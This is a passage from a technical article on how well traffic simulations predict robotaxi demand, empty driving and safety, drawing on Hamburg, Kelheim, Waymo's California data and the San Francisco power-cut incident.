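The criticism fits some studies better than others. The Berlin simulations removed all private car trips within the city, which is not a cautious assumption about ownership, and Milan's fleet consisted mainly of six-seaters. Smaller cars would also increase the capacity of moving traffic by less than might be expected from their size. In the earlier example of cars driving at 10 m/s with a one-second gap, each car takes up 17.5 metres of lane, but the car itself is only 5 metres long. Halving its length reduces the lane space to 15 metres and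 raises capacity by about 17%. Larger gains would require shorter gaps or narrower lanes. Parking benefits more, because the space per car falls from 7.5 metres to 5.

In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) raises a more technical objection to the studies in Naz and Mattingly's review. Most of them use simulations, artificial demand, and travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. Many also assume that travel in an autonomous car costs less or is less tiring. This assumption makes people in the model travel more, so it largely explains the extra distance. Riggs notes that few studies include observed passengers, real fares, or fleets that learn to operate more efficiently, and cites Waymo data in which the share of empty miles fell from about 63% to 44% after 2023.

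Riggs is right that a model which assumes cheaper, easier travel isn't independent evidence that people will travel more. This objection doesn't apply to the Berlin studies, which fixed the number of trips and where all the extra driving came from empty taxis. The operating data also don't show that the simulations overestimated empty driving. With an empty share of 44% and no pooling, the formula above gives an extra 0.79 kilometres for each kilometre that a former driver travels by taxi. The 15% share, which is close to Berlin's, gives 0.18. Waymo's fleets are much smaller than Berlin's simulated one, and taxis in a larger fleet may have less far to drive to their next passengers, but the empty share would have to fall a great deal to reach Berlin's figure.

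Modellers generally present their results as conditional. Bischoff and Maciejewski write that people's travel patterns may change, and that simulations of other cities would produce different numbers. Naz argues for modelling early despite such uncertainty, because governments can still shape policy before many people use the technology. By the time a city could measure the effect of 100,000 taxis, its residents might already have sold their cars and the bus company might have cut its routes.

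## How the predictions compare with services in operation

A forecast for a robotaxi service can be wrong because the program contains an error, the modeller chose a setting badly, or people and vehicles don't behave as the model assumes. Each problem needs a different kind of test. Few researchers have compared a simulated forecast with what happened after the service opened.

### Checking, calibrating and validating a model

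A modeller can check the program by simulating cases with a known answer. A 4-kilometre ride at a constant 10 m/s has to take 400 seconds, and a good dispatcher should find the 6-minute solution in the earlier example with two taxis and two customers. A modeller can also run two programs on the same inputs, as Zwick et al. (2022) did with MATSim and mobiTopp. If the results agree, a programming error is less likely, but an error in the inputs would affect both programs.

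Calibration can produce a close match without showing that the model is right. For example, in a model of how people choose to travel, the modeller can adjust a constant in the utility of taking a taxi until the simulated number of rides equals the real number. Validation requires data that were not used for calibration, such as rides from a different month or with a larger fleet.

A service that doesn't exist yet has no rides to compare with the predictions, but the modeller can test parts of the model. The simulated traffic can be checked against road counts and measured travel times, and the simulated choice between car, bus and bicycle against current travel habits. To test the fleet control, the modeller can run it on recorded requests from an existing service. The model as a whole may still be wrong even if every part passes, because the parts affect one another. In the earlier example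 of a city with 600 requests an hour, a fleet of 250 taxis was overwhelmed when rides and pickups took 10% longer than expected.

Some of these partial tests are weak. *Leveraging Eclipse MOSAIC for Modeling and Analyzing Ride-Hailing Services* compares simulated ride times in Berlin with an operator's logbook. Most of the times were similar, though the simulated cars were slightly faster. The logbook doesn't record routes, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the simulated traffic was too fast or the real drivers had taken slower routes.

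*A multi-functional simulation platform for on-demand ride service operations* (2023) compares the simulated and actual shares of time that vehicles were in use. Its authors chose this measure partly because it is not very sensitive to the details of the market. They calibrated the fleet size to real taxi data. A simulator given real requests and a realistic number of taxis could get this share about right even if it sent the wrong taxi to most passengers.

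The other option is to validate the simulation against a similar service with human drivers or a driverless service in another city. Two German services show how well this can work.

### Replaying MOIA's rides in Hamburg

MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, has run a ride-pooling service with human drivers in Hamburg since 2019. Passengers book in an app, walk to a nearby pickup point and share electric six-seaters. In *Ridepooling in der Modellierung des Gesamtverkehrs* (2021), Kagerbauer, Kostorz and colleagues simulated the service by linking FleetPy to mobiTopp. MOIA commissioned the study, which was part of an evaluation that its operating licence required.

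The researchers first tested FleetPy alone. They gave it real requests from a week in November 2019 and the number of vehicles on duty at each time, up to 250. They then adjusted the limits on waiting times and detours, the stopping time, and other settings until the simulated fleet behaved like the real one.

| Average per ride | Simulation | MOIA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (min:s) | 4:05 | 5:09 | −21% |
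| Ride (min:s) | 19:54 | 19:23 | +3% |
| Extra time due to detours (min:s) | 4:46 | 4:29 | +6% |
| Walk (metres) | 77 | 120 | −36% |

The researchers calibrated the model on the same week, so these differences don't show how well it would predict another week. The comparison also doesn't test how well the model predicts ridership, because the researchers used only requests that had received an offer from MOIA, and simulated passengers declined an offer if the real ones had. The simulated fleet made an offer for 99.1% of these requests.

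Kagerbauer and colleagues suggest that the simulated waits were too short partly because real drivers take time to react to new instructions. If so, that part of the error might disappear with driverless cars. The simulated walks were too short because the model moved every starting point and destination to the nearest node in the street network.

The good match for ride times depends partly on the assumption that each stop takes two minutes. Wilkes, Engelhardt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Autonomous Ride-Pooling in Hamburg* that this is longer than in the real service, to allow for braking, accelerating and imperfect driving. Nobody can say from MOIA's data whether two minutes is also right for a driverless vehicle.

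In *Shifts in perspective*, Zwick, Kuehnel and Hörl (2022) compared a service with drivers to one without. They used MATSim to replay 59,784 MOIA requests from a week in January 2022. Driverless vehicles were available day and night, while human drivers followed MOIA's shift plan, took 30-minute breaks and returned to a depot at the end of each shift.

| | Driverless, without charging | Driverless, with charging | With drivers and charging |
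|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 59,136 | 58,454 | 45,079 |
| Rejected requests | 648 | 1,330 | 14,705 |
| Average wait (min:s) | 4:35 | 4:49 | 6:55 |
| Empty distance share | 16.9% | 21.1% | 29.4% |

Much of the driverless fleet's advantage comes from its longer hours. Its 254 vehicles were available for about three times as many vehicle-hours as the 280 vehicles with drivers. Zwick and colleagues write that their results are not directly comparable with MOIA's real service, because they had to invent details such as the charging equipment. The differences between the columns are still useful. Even if a model reproduced MOIA's current service perfectly, removing the drivers would change waits and empty driving by amounts that nobody has yet been able to check.

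### The forecast for Kelheim

In Kelheim, a Bavarian town of about 17,000 people, researchers published a forecast for a driverless service and later compared it with the outcome. The town already had an on-demand service called KEXI, with three human-driven minivans. In September 2022, it added autonomous electric minibuses that carried passengers on request between fixed stops, without fixed routes. A technical operator still had to be on board.

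Schlenther, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand in a Rural Area*, built a MATSim model of the county and calibrated it on the human-driven service. They adjusted the model's constants until the number of rides matched, with an average of 120 a day in the simulation and 119 in reality. The simulated trips were 11% longer than the real ones (2,338 metres instead of 2,100) but took 7% less time (467 seconds instead of 503).

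In *The Speed of Shared Autonomous Vehicles Is Critical to Their Demand Potential*, Schlenther and Nagel (2025) had no booking data for the autonomous minibuses, so they assumed that passengers would view them much like the minivans, apart from differences the model represented, such as speed and waiting time. They forecast 41 rides a day for two minibuses. They report that in 12 months of operation up to December 2023, the minibuses made 77 rides with 178 passengers, or about 0.8 passengers per day of operation.

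The forecast was therefore about 50 times too high. Schlenther and Nagel compare it with the number of passengers, but the forecast in the original paper was for rides. The real rides carried 2.3 people on average, so the forecast was more than 100 times too high when compared with the number of rides.

Test rides revealed several reasons why the service differed from the predictions. The model used a speed of 18 km/h, based on the manufacturer's specifications, but the minibuses averaged only about 9 km/h in some tests. They braked hard when cars or pedestrians came close, stopped for overhanging branches, and lost contact with the control centre. On some days only one minibus was available. Passengers had trouble booking, many residents thought the vehicles obstructed traffic, and the service didn't reach the railway station.

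Speed mattered so much because the first service area covered only 0.37 square kilometres. In the forecast, the average trip covered 634 metres in a straight line and took 7.8 minutes, including the wait. Walking that trip at 5 km/h takes about 10 minutes if the route is 30% longer than the straight line. At half the speed, the time on board doubles and the minibus trip takes about 12 minutes. The forecast trips mostly replaced walking, so a slower minibus lost its main advantage, which was saving time.

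In early 2024, the project enlarged the fleet to five minibuses and extended the service area, as the simulation had suggested. The average speed rose to 12 km/h, but only 2.3 vehicles were available on average. Ridership rose to 4.4 passengers a day, compared with an original forecast of 103 rides for five minibuses in a similar area. The area, fleet, speed and booking process all improved at about the same time, so the increase in ridership doesn't show that extending the area was the right choice.

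Schlenther and Nagel then recalibrated the model on the 2024 bookings. It now produces 2.6 bookings a day, compared with 2.5 in reality, but they again adjusted a constant to get this result and held back no bookings for validation.

In the recalibrated model with two minibuses, raising the speed from 12 to 18 km/h multiplied the number of passengers by 5.5. If demand reacts as strongly at lower speeds, reducing the speed from 18 to 9 km/h would cut the number of passengers from 41 a day to about 2. Days with only one minibus could explain most of the remaining gap.

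Real passengers may react less strongly to changes in speed than the model's passengers do. In *How System Configuration Shapes Demand*, Schlenther (2025) reports that ridership in the model rises by about 2.5% to 3% for every 1% increase in passengers' overall speed, including waiting time. Surveys imply that a 1% change in travel time changes ridership by only 0.5% to 1.5%. Even at the upper end of that range, doubling the travel time would have left about 14 passengers a day. The rest of the gap between predicted and actual ridership would then come from problems that the model doesn't represent, such as difficult booking and a poor public image.

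The Kelheim result provides little evidence about demand for robotaxis in large cities, where the cars are faster and the service areas much larger. It does show a serious risk in forecasting. The model reproduced the human-driven service well but failed for the driverless one, mostly because of the researchers' assumptions about the vehicles and passengers. Running the forecast before launch with the vehicles at half the manufacturer's speed figure would have shown how much the prediction depended on that figure.

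Other transport forecasts have failed for similar reasons. Schlenther and Nagel cite a study of 210 projects in 14 countries in which passenger forecasts for rail were too high by an average of 106%. They also cite an evaluation of nine US public transport projects, all of which had far fewer passengers than forecast. Optimistic assumptions about service frequency and speed contributed most to the error. Later US forecasts were more accurate, with 9 of 19 projects within 20% of the prediction.

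Schlenther and Nagel know of no other study that compares a simulated demand forecast for a new service, as opposed to new infrastructure, with real data. Operators nevertheless use such models. According to MATSim's *Show Case*, MOIA has used MATSim to assess pooled services in Munich, Zurich and Graz as well as in the cities where it operates.

### Live trials of dispatch rules

An operator that already has a fleet can test a dispatch rule on real passengers, but running two rules side by side distorts the comparison because both draw on one pool of idle cars. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that a dispatch decision also affects future passengers by changing where cars will be later. Standard methods for analysing experiments don't account for these effects because they assume that treating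 one customer doesn't affect the others.

Ride-hailing companies use switchback trials to reduce this problem. The whole city alternates between the old rule and the new one, using each for a set period. All cars follow the same rule at any one time, so the two rules don't compete for idle cars. The previous rule still has some influence because each period starts with the cars where that rule left them. Analysts can ignore the first part of each period or use a method that accounts for the carry-over.

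Such trials take time because demand varies. Suppose the number of completed rides varies by 10% from one hour to the next, and the hours are independent. To measure the difference between two rules to within ±2%, an analyst needs about 192 hours with each rule, or 16 days in total. In the earlier example with identical requests, five simulated days were enough.

Lyft, a US ride-hailing company, tested a dispatch rule that estimates drivers' future earnings and learns during use. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* reports weeks of switchback trials in most of Lyft's markets. The rule let drivers serve millions more riders a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. Lyft introduced it everywhere in 2021. Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight (2023) that the gain came from making better use of drivers, not from more people using Lyft. This suggests that more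 of the existing requests ended in a ride.

The result is strong evidence that better dispatch can increase the number of rides without adding cars. It doesn't validate a simulator, because the $30 million gain was measured rather than simulated. To use a trial for validation, an operator would simulate the same weeks under both dispatch rules before seeing the results, then compare the predicted difference with the measured one. A robotaxi company could do this in a city where it already operates to get some evidence of how far to trust the simulator in the next city.

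Robotaxis would make such a trial simpler, because they follow every instruction and stay in service when earnings fall. But a trial that switches rules every few hours can't show how demand changes after months of shorter waits, and it can't test a fleet the operator hasn't bought. Martin explains that a dispatch rule that learns keeps changing by itself, so a team testing prices at the same time can no longer hold everything else constant.

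### Waymo's empty miles in California

Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed Waymo's public reports to the California Public Utilities Commission from August 2023, when its full-time commercial service began, to December 2025. In that time, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and its cars drove 86.3 million miles. The number of trips grew by an average of 15% a month, doubling about every five months.

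The reports divide the miles into three categories: repositioning or waiting for a request, driving to a pickup, and driving with a passenger. Over the whole period, the cars had a passenger on board for 53.6% of their miles. The monthly share started at 36% and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025.

The table takes 56% as the share at the end of 2025. The last row follows from the first two.

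| | August 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles with a passenger | 36% | 56% |
| Empty miles per trip | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Miles with a passenger per trip | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The empty share fell from 64% to 44% partly because rides became longer. If rides had stayed at 2.9 miles, it would have fallen only to about 49%. Abdelhalim finds that rides have become longer since mid-2025, probably because Waymo expanded into suburbs and began using freeways. The empty share hardly changed in those months, so empty driving per trip must have grown at about the same rate as the rides.

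The average time between the end of one trip and the start of the next fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The share of miles spent driving to pickups also fell slowly but steadily. The share for repositioning and waiting varied without a clear trend.

Trips averaged about 1.4 passengers throughout. Waymo doesn't combine separate bookings, so this figure mainly reflects how many people travel together. Abdelhalim takes it as a sign that people are reluctant to share rides, but it is little evidence of whether strangers would share a cheaper ride.

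### Why the simulated shares are lower

Waymo's cars drive empty much more than most simulated fleets.

| Fleet | Source | Empty share |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo in California, second half of 2025 | Operating data | 43% to 45% |
| Hamburg's conventional taxis, 2016 | Operating data | 53.4% |
| Pooled service in Hamburg, 254 driverless vehicles with charging | Simulation | 21.1% |
| Pooled service in Hamburg, 3,500 driverless vehicles | Simulation | 15.9% |
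| Berlin, 100,000 autonomous taxis | Simulation | 14.5% (of driving time) |

Low density is a natural explanation. Four times as many idle cars per square kilometre would halve the drive to the pickup, according to the distance formula given earlier. The steady fall in Waymo's pickup miles fits this, but density doesn't explain why the share for repositioning and waiting hasn't fallen.

The Hamburg simulation also suggests that vehicle density does not fully explain the difference in empty driving. It had 254 vehicles in 198 square kilometres, about 1.3 per square kilometre, while Waymo had about 2.9 per square kilometre in Los Angeles, according to the Bloomberg estimates cited earlier. Pooling accounts for some of the difference. If a vehicle with one passenger drives a kilometre to collect another, that kilometre counts as occupied, while a Waymo car drives to every pickup empty.

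Charging and distant depots add empty miles too. In the simulation by Zwick and colleagues, charging at three depots raised the driverless fleet's empty share from 16.9% to 21.1%. With 64 additional charging sites across the city, the share fell to 17.6%. The effect could be larger for a company whose depots are farther away. If a car drives 150 miles a day, including two 10-mile round trips to a depot, those trips make up 13% of its distance. California's three categories don't list depot trips separately, so outsiders can't tell how much they add to Waymo's empty miles.

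Parking rules could explain why repositioning hasn't declined. If cars keep moving because they can't find a legal place to stop, those miles count as repositioning or waiting. The San Francisco study described earlier found that a complete ban on kerbside waiting would raise the fleet's total distance by 60%, but the city has no such ban. The monthly totals for repositioning and waiting also don't distinguish aimless circling from useful drives to districts where Waymo expects requests.

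The models are probably too optimistic as well. In the Berlin simulation, idle taxis stayed where they had dropped off their last passenger until they were assigned another pickup, so they drove empty only on the way to pickups. A fair comparison would therefore leave out Waymo's repositioning miles. In the Hamburg calibration, waits were still 21% too short after adjustment, which suggests that simulated vehicles may also reach passengers too easily.

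The choice of software can also affect the result. Schlenther and Nagel cite a comparison in which two MATSim extensions were run with MOIA's recorded demand. Travel and waiting times were similar, but fleet efficiency differed. A modeller who checks only waiting times might therefore still get the share of empty driving wrong.

Services with human drivers give another reason to doubt the lowest forecasts of empty driving. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that US ride-hailing cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, which is close to Waymo's figure. Uber and Lyft have far more cars than Waymo in most cities, so a large fleet doesn't necessarily keep empty driving low. But their drivers decide where to wait and when to go home, and a centrally managed fleet could avoid some of the empty miles that result.

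The available data don't show how much each cause contributes. Density clearly affects the drive to the pickup, and the Berlin model leaves out repositioning by design. The effects of depots and parking on Waymo's fleet remain guesses.

### Growing fleets and mature fleets

Waymo's figures don't refute the Berlin forecast, because the forecast describes a city where 100,000 taxis have replaced every private car trip. In October 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was about 4% of that size and spread over many cities. A growing company also sends cars into new districts before many people there use the service.

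Statewide averages can hide progress in individual cities. Suppose cars drive 35% of their miles empty in an established city and 60% in a new one. If the new city's share of the company's miles grows from 10% to 40%, the company's overall share of empty miles rises from 37.5% to 45%, even though neither city has changed. Waymo's expansion in Los Angeles could have had this effect.

Simulations of Hamburg suggest that growth eventually reduces the share of driving done without passengers. Wilkes and colleagues compared a service that had 500 vehicles with human drivers to a driverless one that had 3,500 vehicles, charged a quarter of the fare and covered the whole city. During the morning peak, the number of passengers rose from about 2,000 to 20,700, and the empty share fell from 28.7% to 15.9%.

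The researchers attribute the improvement to more pooling and a higher density of vehicles. But the smaller fleet also had to follow drivers' shifts. In Zwick and colleagues' simulations, removing drivers lowered the empty share by about 8 percentage points without any growth in demand. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different programs and periods, but it suggests that scale may account for less than the full 13-point drop.

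At 3.6 passenger miles per trip, Waymo's cars would have to cut their empty driving from 2.8 miles per trip to about 0.6 for empty miles to make up 15% of the total. If all empty driving fell with density as pickup distances do, this would take nearly 20 times as many idle cars per square kilometre. Even that might not be enough, because repositioning has not followed this pattern so far.

The figures so far don't confirm that growth will solve the problem, either. The share of miles driven empty stopped falling in mid-2025, and it was 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47.9% in the third, according to the later data described at the beginning. The forecasts would look doubtful if a large fleet served the same area for several years, with many requests per square kilometre and adequate parking, and still drove more than 40% of its miles empty. Researchers would need data for individual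 cities to recognise such a case.

### What the public data leave out

The regulator publishes Waymo's reports with heavy redactions because operators claim that much of the content is confidential. Abdelhalim could use monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles in each category. Outsiders can use these totals to check a simulated fleet's average trip length and the share of miles it drives without passengers, but they need more detail to test the rest of a model.

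| Missing detail | What researchers could check with it |
|---|---|
| Miles by city and hour | Whether empty driving falls as density rises, and how much of it happens in the rush hour |
| Waiting times and unserved requests | Whether the fleet is large enough |
| Reason for each empty drive | The effects of depots, charging and parking |
| Start and end of each trip, at least by district | Whether simulated passengers travel where real ones do |

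Requests that end without a ride are especially important because a company that turns away distant passengers will have shorter pickup drives and do less of its driving empty, even though its service is worse. A researcher who sees only completed trips would mistake this for greater efficiency. An operator could publish figures by district and hour without revealing individual journeys, though competitors might still learn where its customers are.

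Without such data, forecasts for a new city have to rely on averages from elsewhere. For example, in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* (2026), Open Plans, a group that campaigns on the use of New York's streets, concludes that replacing an Uber or Lyft car with a robotaxi would increase driving and congestion there. The group also expects the shortage of parking to raise Waymo's empty miles dramatically. Waymo had permission only to test cars with a safety driver in New York, and that permit expired in March 2026, so the group's conclusion is extrapolated from services in other cities.

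The effect of parking is plausible, but New York also has very dense demand, which would shorten the drives to pickups and the gaps between rides. California's averages don't show which effect would be stronger in Manhattan. The comparison with Uber and Lyft also depends on how far their cars drive empty in New York, since Waymo's share of empty driving in California is close to the US estimate for ride-hailing.

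Open Plans recommends that New York require robotaxi companies to share their data. If the city made this a condition of the first permits, it could compare a simulated forecast with the results from a small fleet before allowing a larger fleet.

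## What a traffic simulation cannot show about an autonomous taxi service

Although better operating data would let researchers check a city-scale model's predictions of waiting times and empty driving, the model still couldn't show how safely the taxis drive, because it doesn't contain the operator's driving software.

### Why SUMO can't estimate a crash rate

SUMO's default rule leaves each car room to stop, so ordinary simulated driving is meant to be free of collisions, however many taxis the modeller adds. According to SUMO's *Safety* guide, the program records a collision as soon as the gap between two cars falls below the distance they keep when stationary, 2.5 metres by default. Since the default rule should prevent this, a recorded collision is mainly a sign of a problem in the simulation. Jakob Erdmann wrote on the project's mailing list that collisions at junctions can result from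 errors in the shape of the network or from bugs.

A modeller can make simulated drivers crash by setting a probability that they run red lights or ignore other cars. The number of crashes then depends on that probability, so it is not evidence about the software in a real taxi.

The default rule excludes rear-end collisions. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which these made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, also investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions.

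Real driving software can also misread the road. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. A simulated taxi wouldn't make this mistake, because it gets lane closures directly from SUMO and never has to recognise a row of cones.

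### Counting near misses

Crashes are rare even on real roads, so safety researchers often use surrogate measures, which are estimates of how close two vehicles came to crashing, based on their positions and speeds. SUMO records these measures through an optional component that the modeller attaches to selected vehicles. The table gives the main measures in SUMO's *SSM Device* guide. The first two formulas apply when one car is following another.

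| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until the cars touch if neither changes speed | gap / speed difference | 3 s |
| Deceleration to avoid a crash | Constant braking the following car needs | speed difference² / (2 × gap) | 3 m/s² |
| Post-encroachment time | Time between one car leaving a crossing point and the next arriving | second car's arrival − first car's exit | 2 s |

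Suppose a taxi driving at 14 m/s is 12 metres behind a car driving at 8 m/s. The time to collision is 12 / 6 = 2 seconds, which SUMO counts as a conflict. The braking needed to avoid a collision is 36 / 24 = 1.5 m/s², which is half the threshold for a conflict based on braking. Because the same encounter is a conflict by only one of these measures, a study needs to state which measure and threshold it used.

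Simulated measures such as near misses depend on the assumptions of the driving model. If the modeller removes random slowdowns from the taxis on the assumption that computers drive smoothly, the number of near misses may fall, but nobody has tested whether the real software drives that way.

Hard braking is another example. According to the California State Assembly, companies with a testing permit must now report when a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by 3 m/s or more. The rule applies on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. A car in SUMO normally brakes at no more than 4.5 m/s², so a default simulation would contain almost no such events, however often the real taxis brake hard.

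The tool records encounters between vehicles but not with pedestrians. It also doesn't record sideways conflicts with traffic in the next lane, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped taxi and nearly hits the car alongside.

Surrogate measures, such as the number of close encounters, are more useful for comparing street layouts. After checking simulated encounters against video of a similar street, a modeller could test whether moving a pickup zone away from a junction reduces their number. Estimating crashes from that number would also require data on how often real close encounters end in a collision.

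### The San Francisco power cut

A fleet can also fail without a crash. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic during any given hour. If the stops are independent, one taxi stops per hour on average, and the chance of ten or more stopping in the same hour is about 1 in 10 million. But if all the stops have a common cause, the whole fleet can stop at once about every six weeks, with the same average. A model that uses only the average would not show this risk.

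On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. That day, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals, and the many requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the street for a response and added to the congestion.

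According to the California State Assembly's paper, which gives no source for the figure, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo announced a suspension of the service a little after 7 p.m. and had its fleet back on the road on Sunday afternoon.

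Lost connections may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. In its account, Waymo mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how many cars couldn't reach the remote staff at all.

Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, and the company writes that the confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages. The problem appeared only when a large outage affected a large fleet, after years of driving with fewer cars.

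### Simulating a failure that is already known

A traffic simulator would not have predicted the backlog, because the requests came from Waymo's software and procedures. A simulated taxi would have followed SUMO's right-of-way rules at each dark junction and crossed. But now that the failure is known, a modeller can study its effects.

The first step would be to estimate how long cars wait for remote employees to answer their requests. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests from 8 to 32 a minute, the backlog grows by 12 a minute. After half an hour, 360 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 18 minutes. In practice, the backlog would grow more slowly because waiting cars make no new requests.

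The modeller would then switch off the signals in part of the simulated city and make taxis stop in their lanes for the calculated times. The software company TETCOS describes a similar method for simulating accidents by stopping a vehicle in its lane. The modeller would also need to account for SUMO's teleporting, which would clear some of the jams under study.

Such a simulation could help settle how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. The company mainly blames the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals. Modellers could simulate the evening with and without the stopped taxis and compare the delays. They would need to know when, where and for how long each taxi stopped, and to assume how human drivers behave at dark signals.

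The modeller could also test remedies, such as more remote staff or an instruction to pull over. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) points out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A simulator that tracks each car's position can show which order works.

Other shared failures differ in how much a modeller can know in advance. A closed depot is fairly easy to simulate. In the Manhattan charging study described earlier, about 1,000 cars an hour would run low on charge if the only depot closed at peak time.

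A software fault is much harder to anticipate. In 2021, a Pony AI test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's paper, tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic function to flag the car's location as wrong. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The recall covered only three vehicles, but the same fault in an update sent to thousands could stop many of them under the same conditions. A modeller can simulate 500 taxis stopping at once, but can't tell from a traffic model whether an update contains such a fault.

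### Emergency crews, pickups and the public

A modeller can estimate some effects of other disruptions if the necessary data exist. The last column of the table below lists what someone has to observe on real streets or in tests with the real software.

| Issue | What a model can estimate with data | What has to be observed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles | Delay to a fire engine when taxis block certain streets | Whether taxis respond to sirens and hand signals, and whether crews can move them |
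| Irregular pickups | Delay from stops of known length and position | Where taxis stop when the kerb is full, and how long passengers take to find them |
| Remote assistance | Waiting times for a given number of staff and requests | What makes cars ask for help, and whether the connection holds |
| Public reaction | The effect of lower demand or a smaller permitted fleet | Whether people avoid the service or obstruct the cars, and how regulators respond |

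Under California's new rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a restricted zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. If the cars have to be out by then, the size of the zone matters. A taxi covers 600 metres in two minutes at an average of 18 km/h, but only about 170 metres in a jam at 5 km/h. A simulation could estimate how many taxis would still be inside the zone after two minutes.

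A traffic simulation cannot show whether the company's equipment works. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and Waymo cars were caught in the gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie about reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed. Lurie asked for proof that such systems can handle large incidents. A realistic drill with police officers and real cars would be better evidence of that than a simulation.

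Lawmakers and regulators have also responded to robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state's penalty applies when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proposal for national procedures at fires, crashes and road closures.

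Pickups cause smaller but far more frequent disruptions. A simulator can calculate the delay behind a taxi waiting in the lane if the modeller changes SUMO's default stop settings. However, only observation can show how often passengers keep a taxi waiting for five minutes.

Public reaction is the hardest of the four to forecast. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The California State Assembly's paper also cites a survey in San Francisco in which 51% of pedestrians and cyclists trusted autonomous vehicles, compared with 72.5% of people who rode in them. A modeller could use these figures to vary demand, but they don't show how many people would refuse a cheap ride. Riding in the cars may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to ride.

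### Tests of the driving software

Other tests supply the missing evidence about safety. A construction closure like the one on Highway 101 shows what each can contribute.

In a sensor simulation, engineers feed the software artificial data from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and check whether the software recognises traffic cones at night or in rain. In a scenario simulation, they can assume correct recognition and test what the car does, for example when a truck blocks the only open lane. They can repeat the scenario thousands of times with different speeds and gaps. Both methods can test only situations that someone has thought of or that engineers recreate from recorded drives.

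Driving the real car around real cones on a closed track tests its brakes and sensors together and shows whether the simulated sensor data were realistic, but a track has room for only a few situations. Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to road closures that nobody planned for, with a person ready to take over.

Measuring rare events through road driving takes a long time. California requires 50,000 test miles from most applicants for a deployment permit. At the US average of 75 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.04 injuries over that distance, so a test without injuries is very weak evidence about the injury rate. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below 1.33 per 100 million miles, a company would need about 225 million miles without a death (3 / 1.33 × 100 million).

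The remaining step is staged expansion, in which a company gradually adds cars, districts and hours. This can reveal problems that depend on the size of the fleet, such as several cars entering the same closure or a shortage of remote staff. Paoletto reports that Waymo's process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. But a stage can reveal a problem only if its trigger occurs during that stage, as the power cut shows. Companies can make up for this with drills, such as sending remote staff many simulated requests at once.

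### Coupling SUMO to a driving simulator

Engineers can also connect a traffic simulator to a driving simulator. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, creates a three-dimensional street scene and the sensor data a car would receive there. In a coupled run, SUMO moves the background traffic, and a bridge program copies the vehicles' positions into CARLA's scene. The driving software uses CARLA's sensor data to steer and brake. The bridge then sends the car's new position back to SUMO through TraCI, and the surrounding traffic reacts to it.

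Simulating the surrounding traffic in SUMO lets engineers test the car's software in traffic that continues beyond the range of its sensors. If the car hesitates at a junction and a queue forms behind it, SUMO can show how far the queue spreads, which a driving simulator with a few scripted cars would not.

SUMO and CARLA need matching road maps and a common clock to run together. If the driving software needs 20 updates a second, SUMO has to calculate 20 times as many steps as usual. CARLA also has to generate sensor data for every car under test. Coupled runs therefore suit one car or a small group on a few streets better than a whole fleet.

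The results could still improve a city-scale model by replacing some of the modeller's guesses about autonomous driving. Engineers could measure how long the real software waits at junctions and how much distance it keeps from other vehicles, then give SUMO's simulated taxis the same values.

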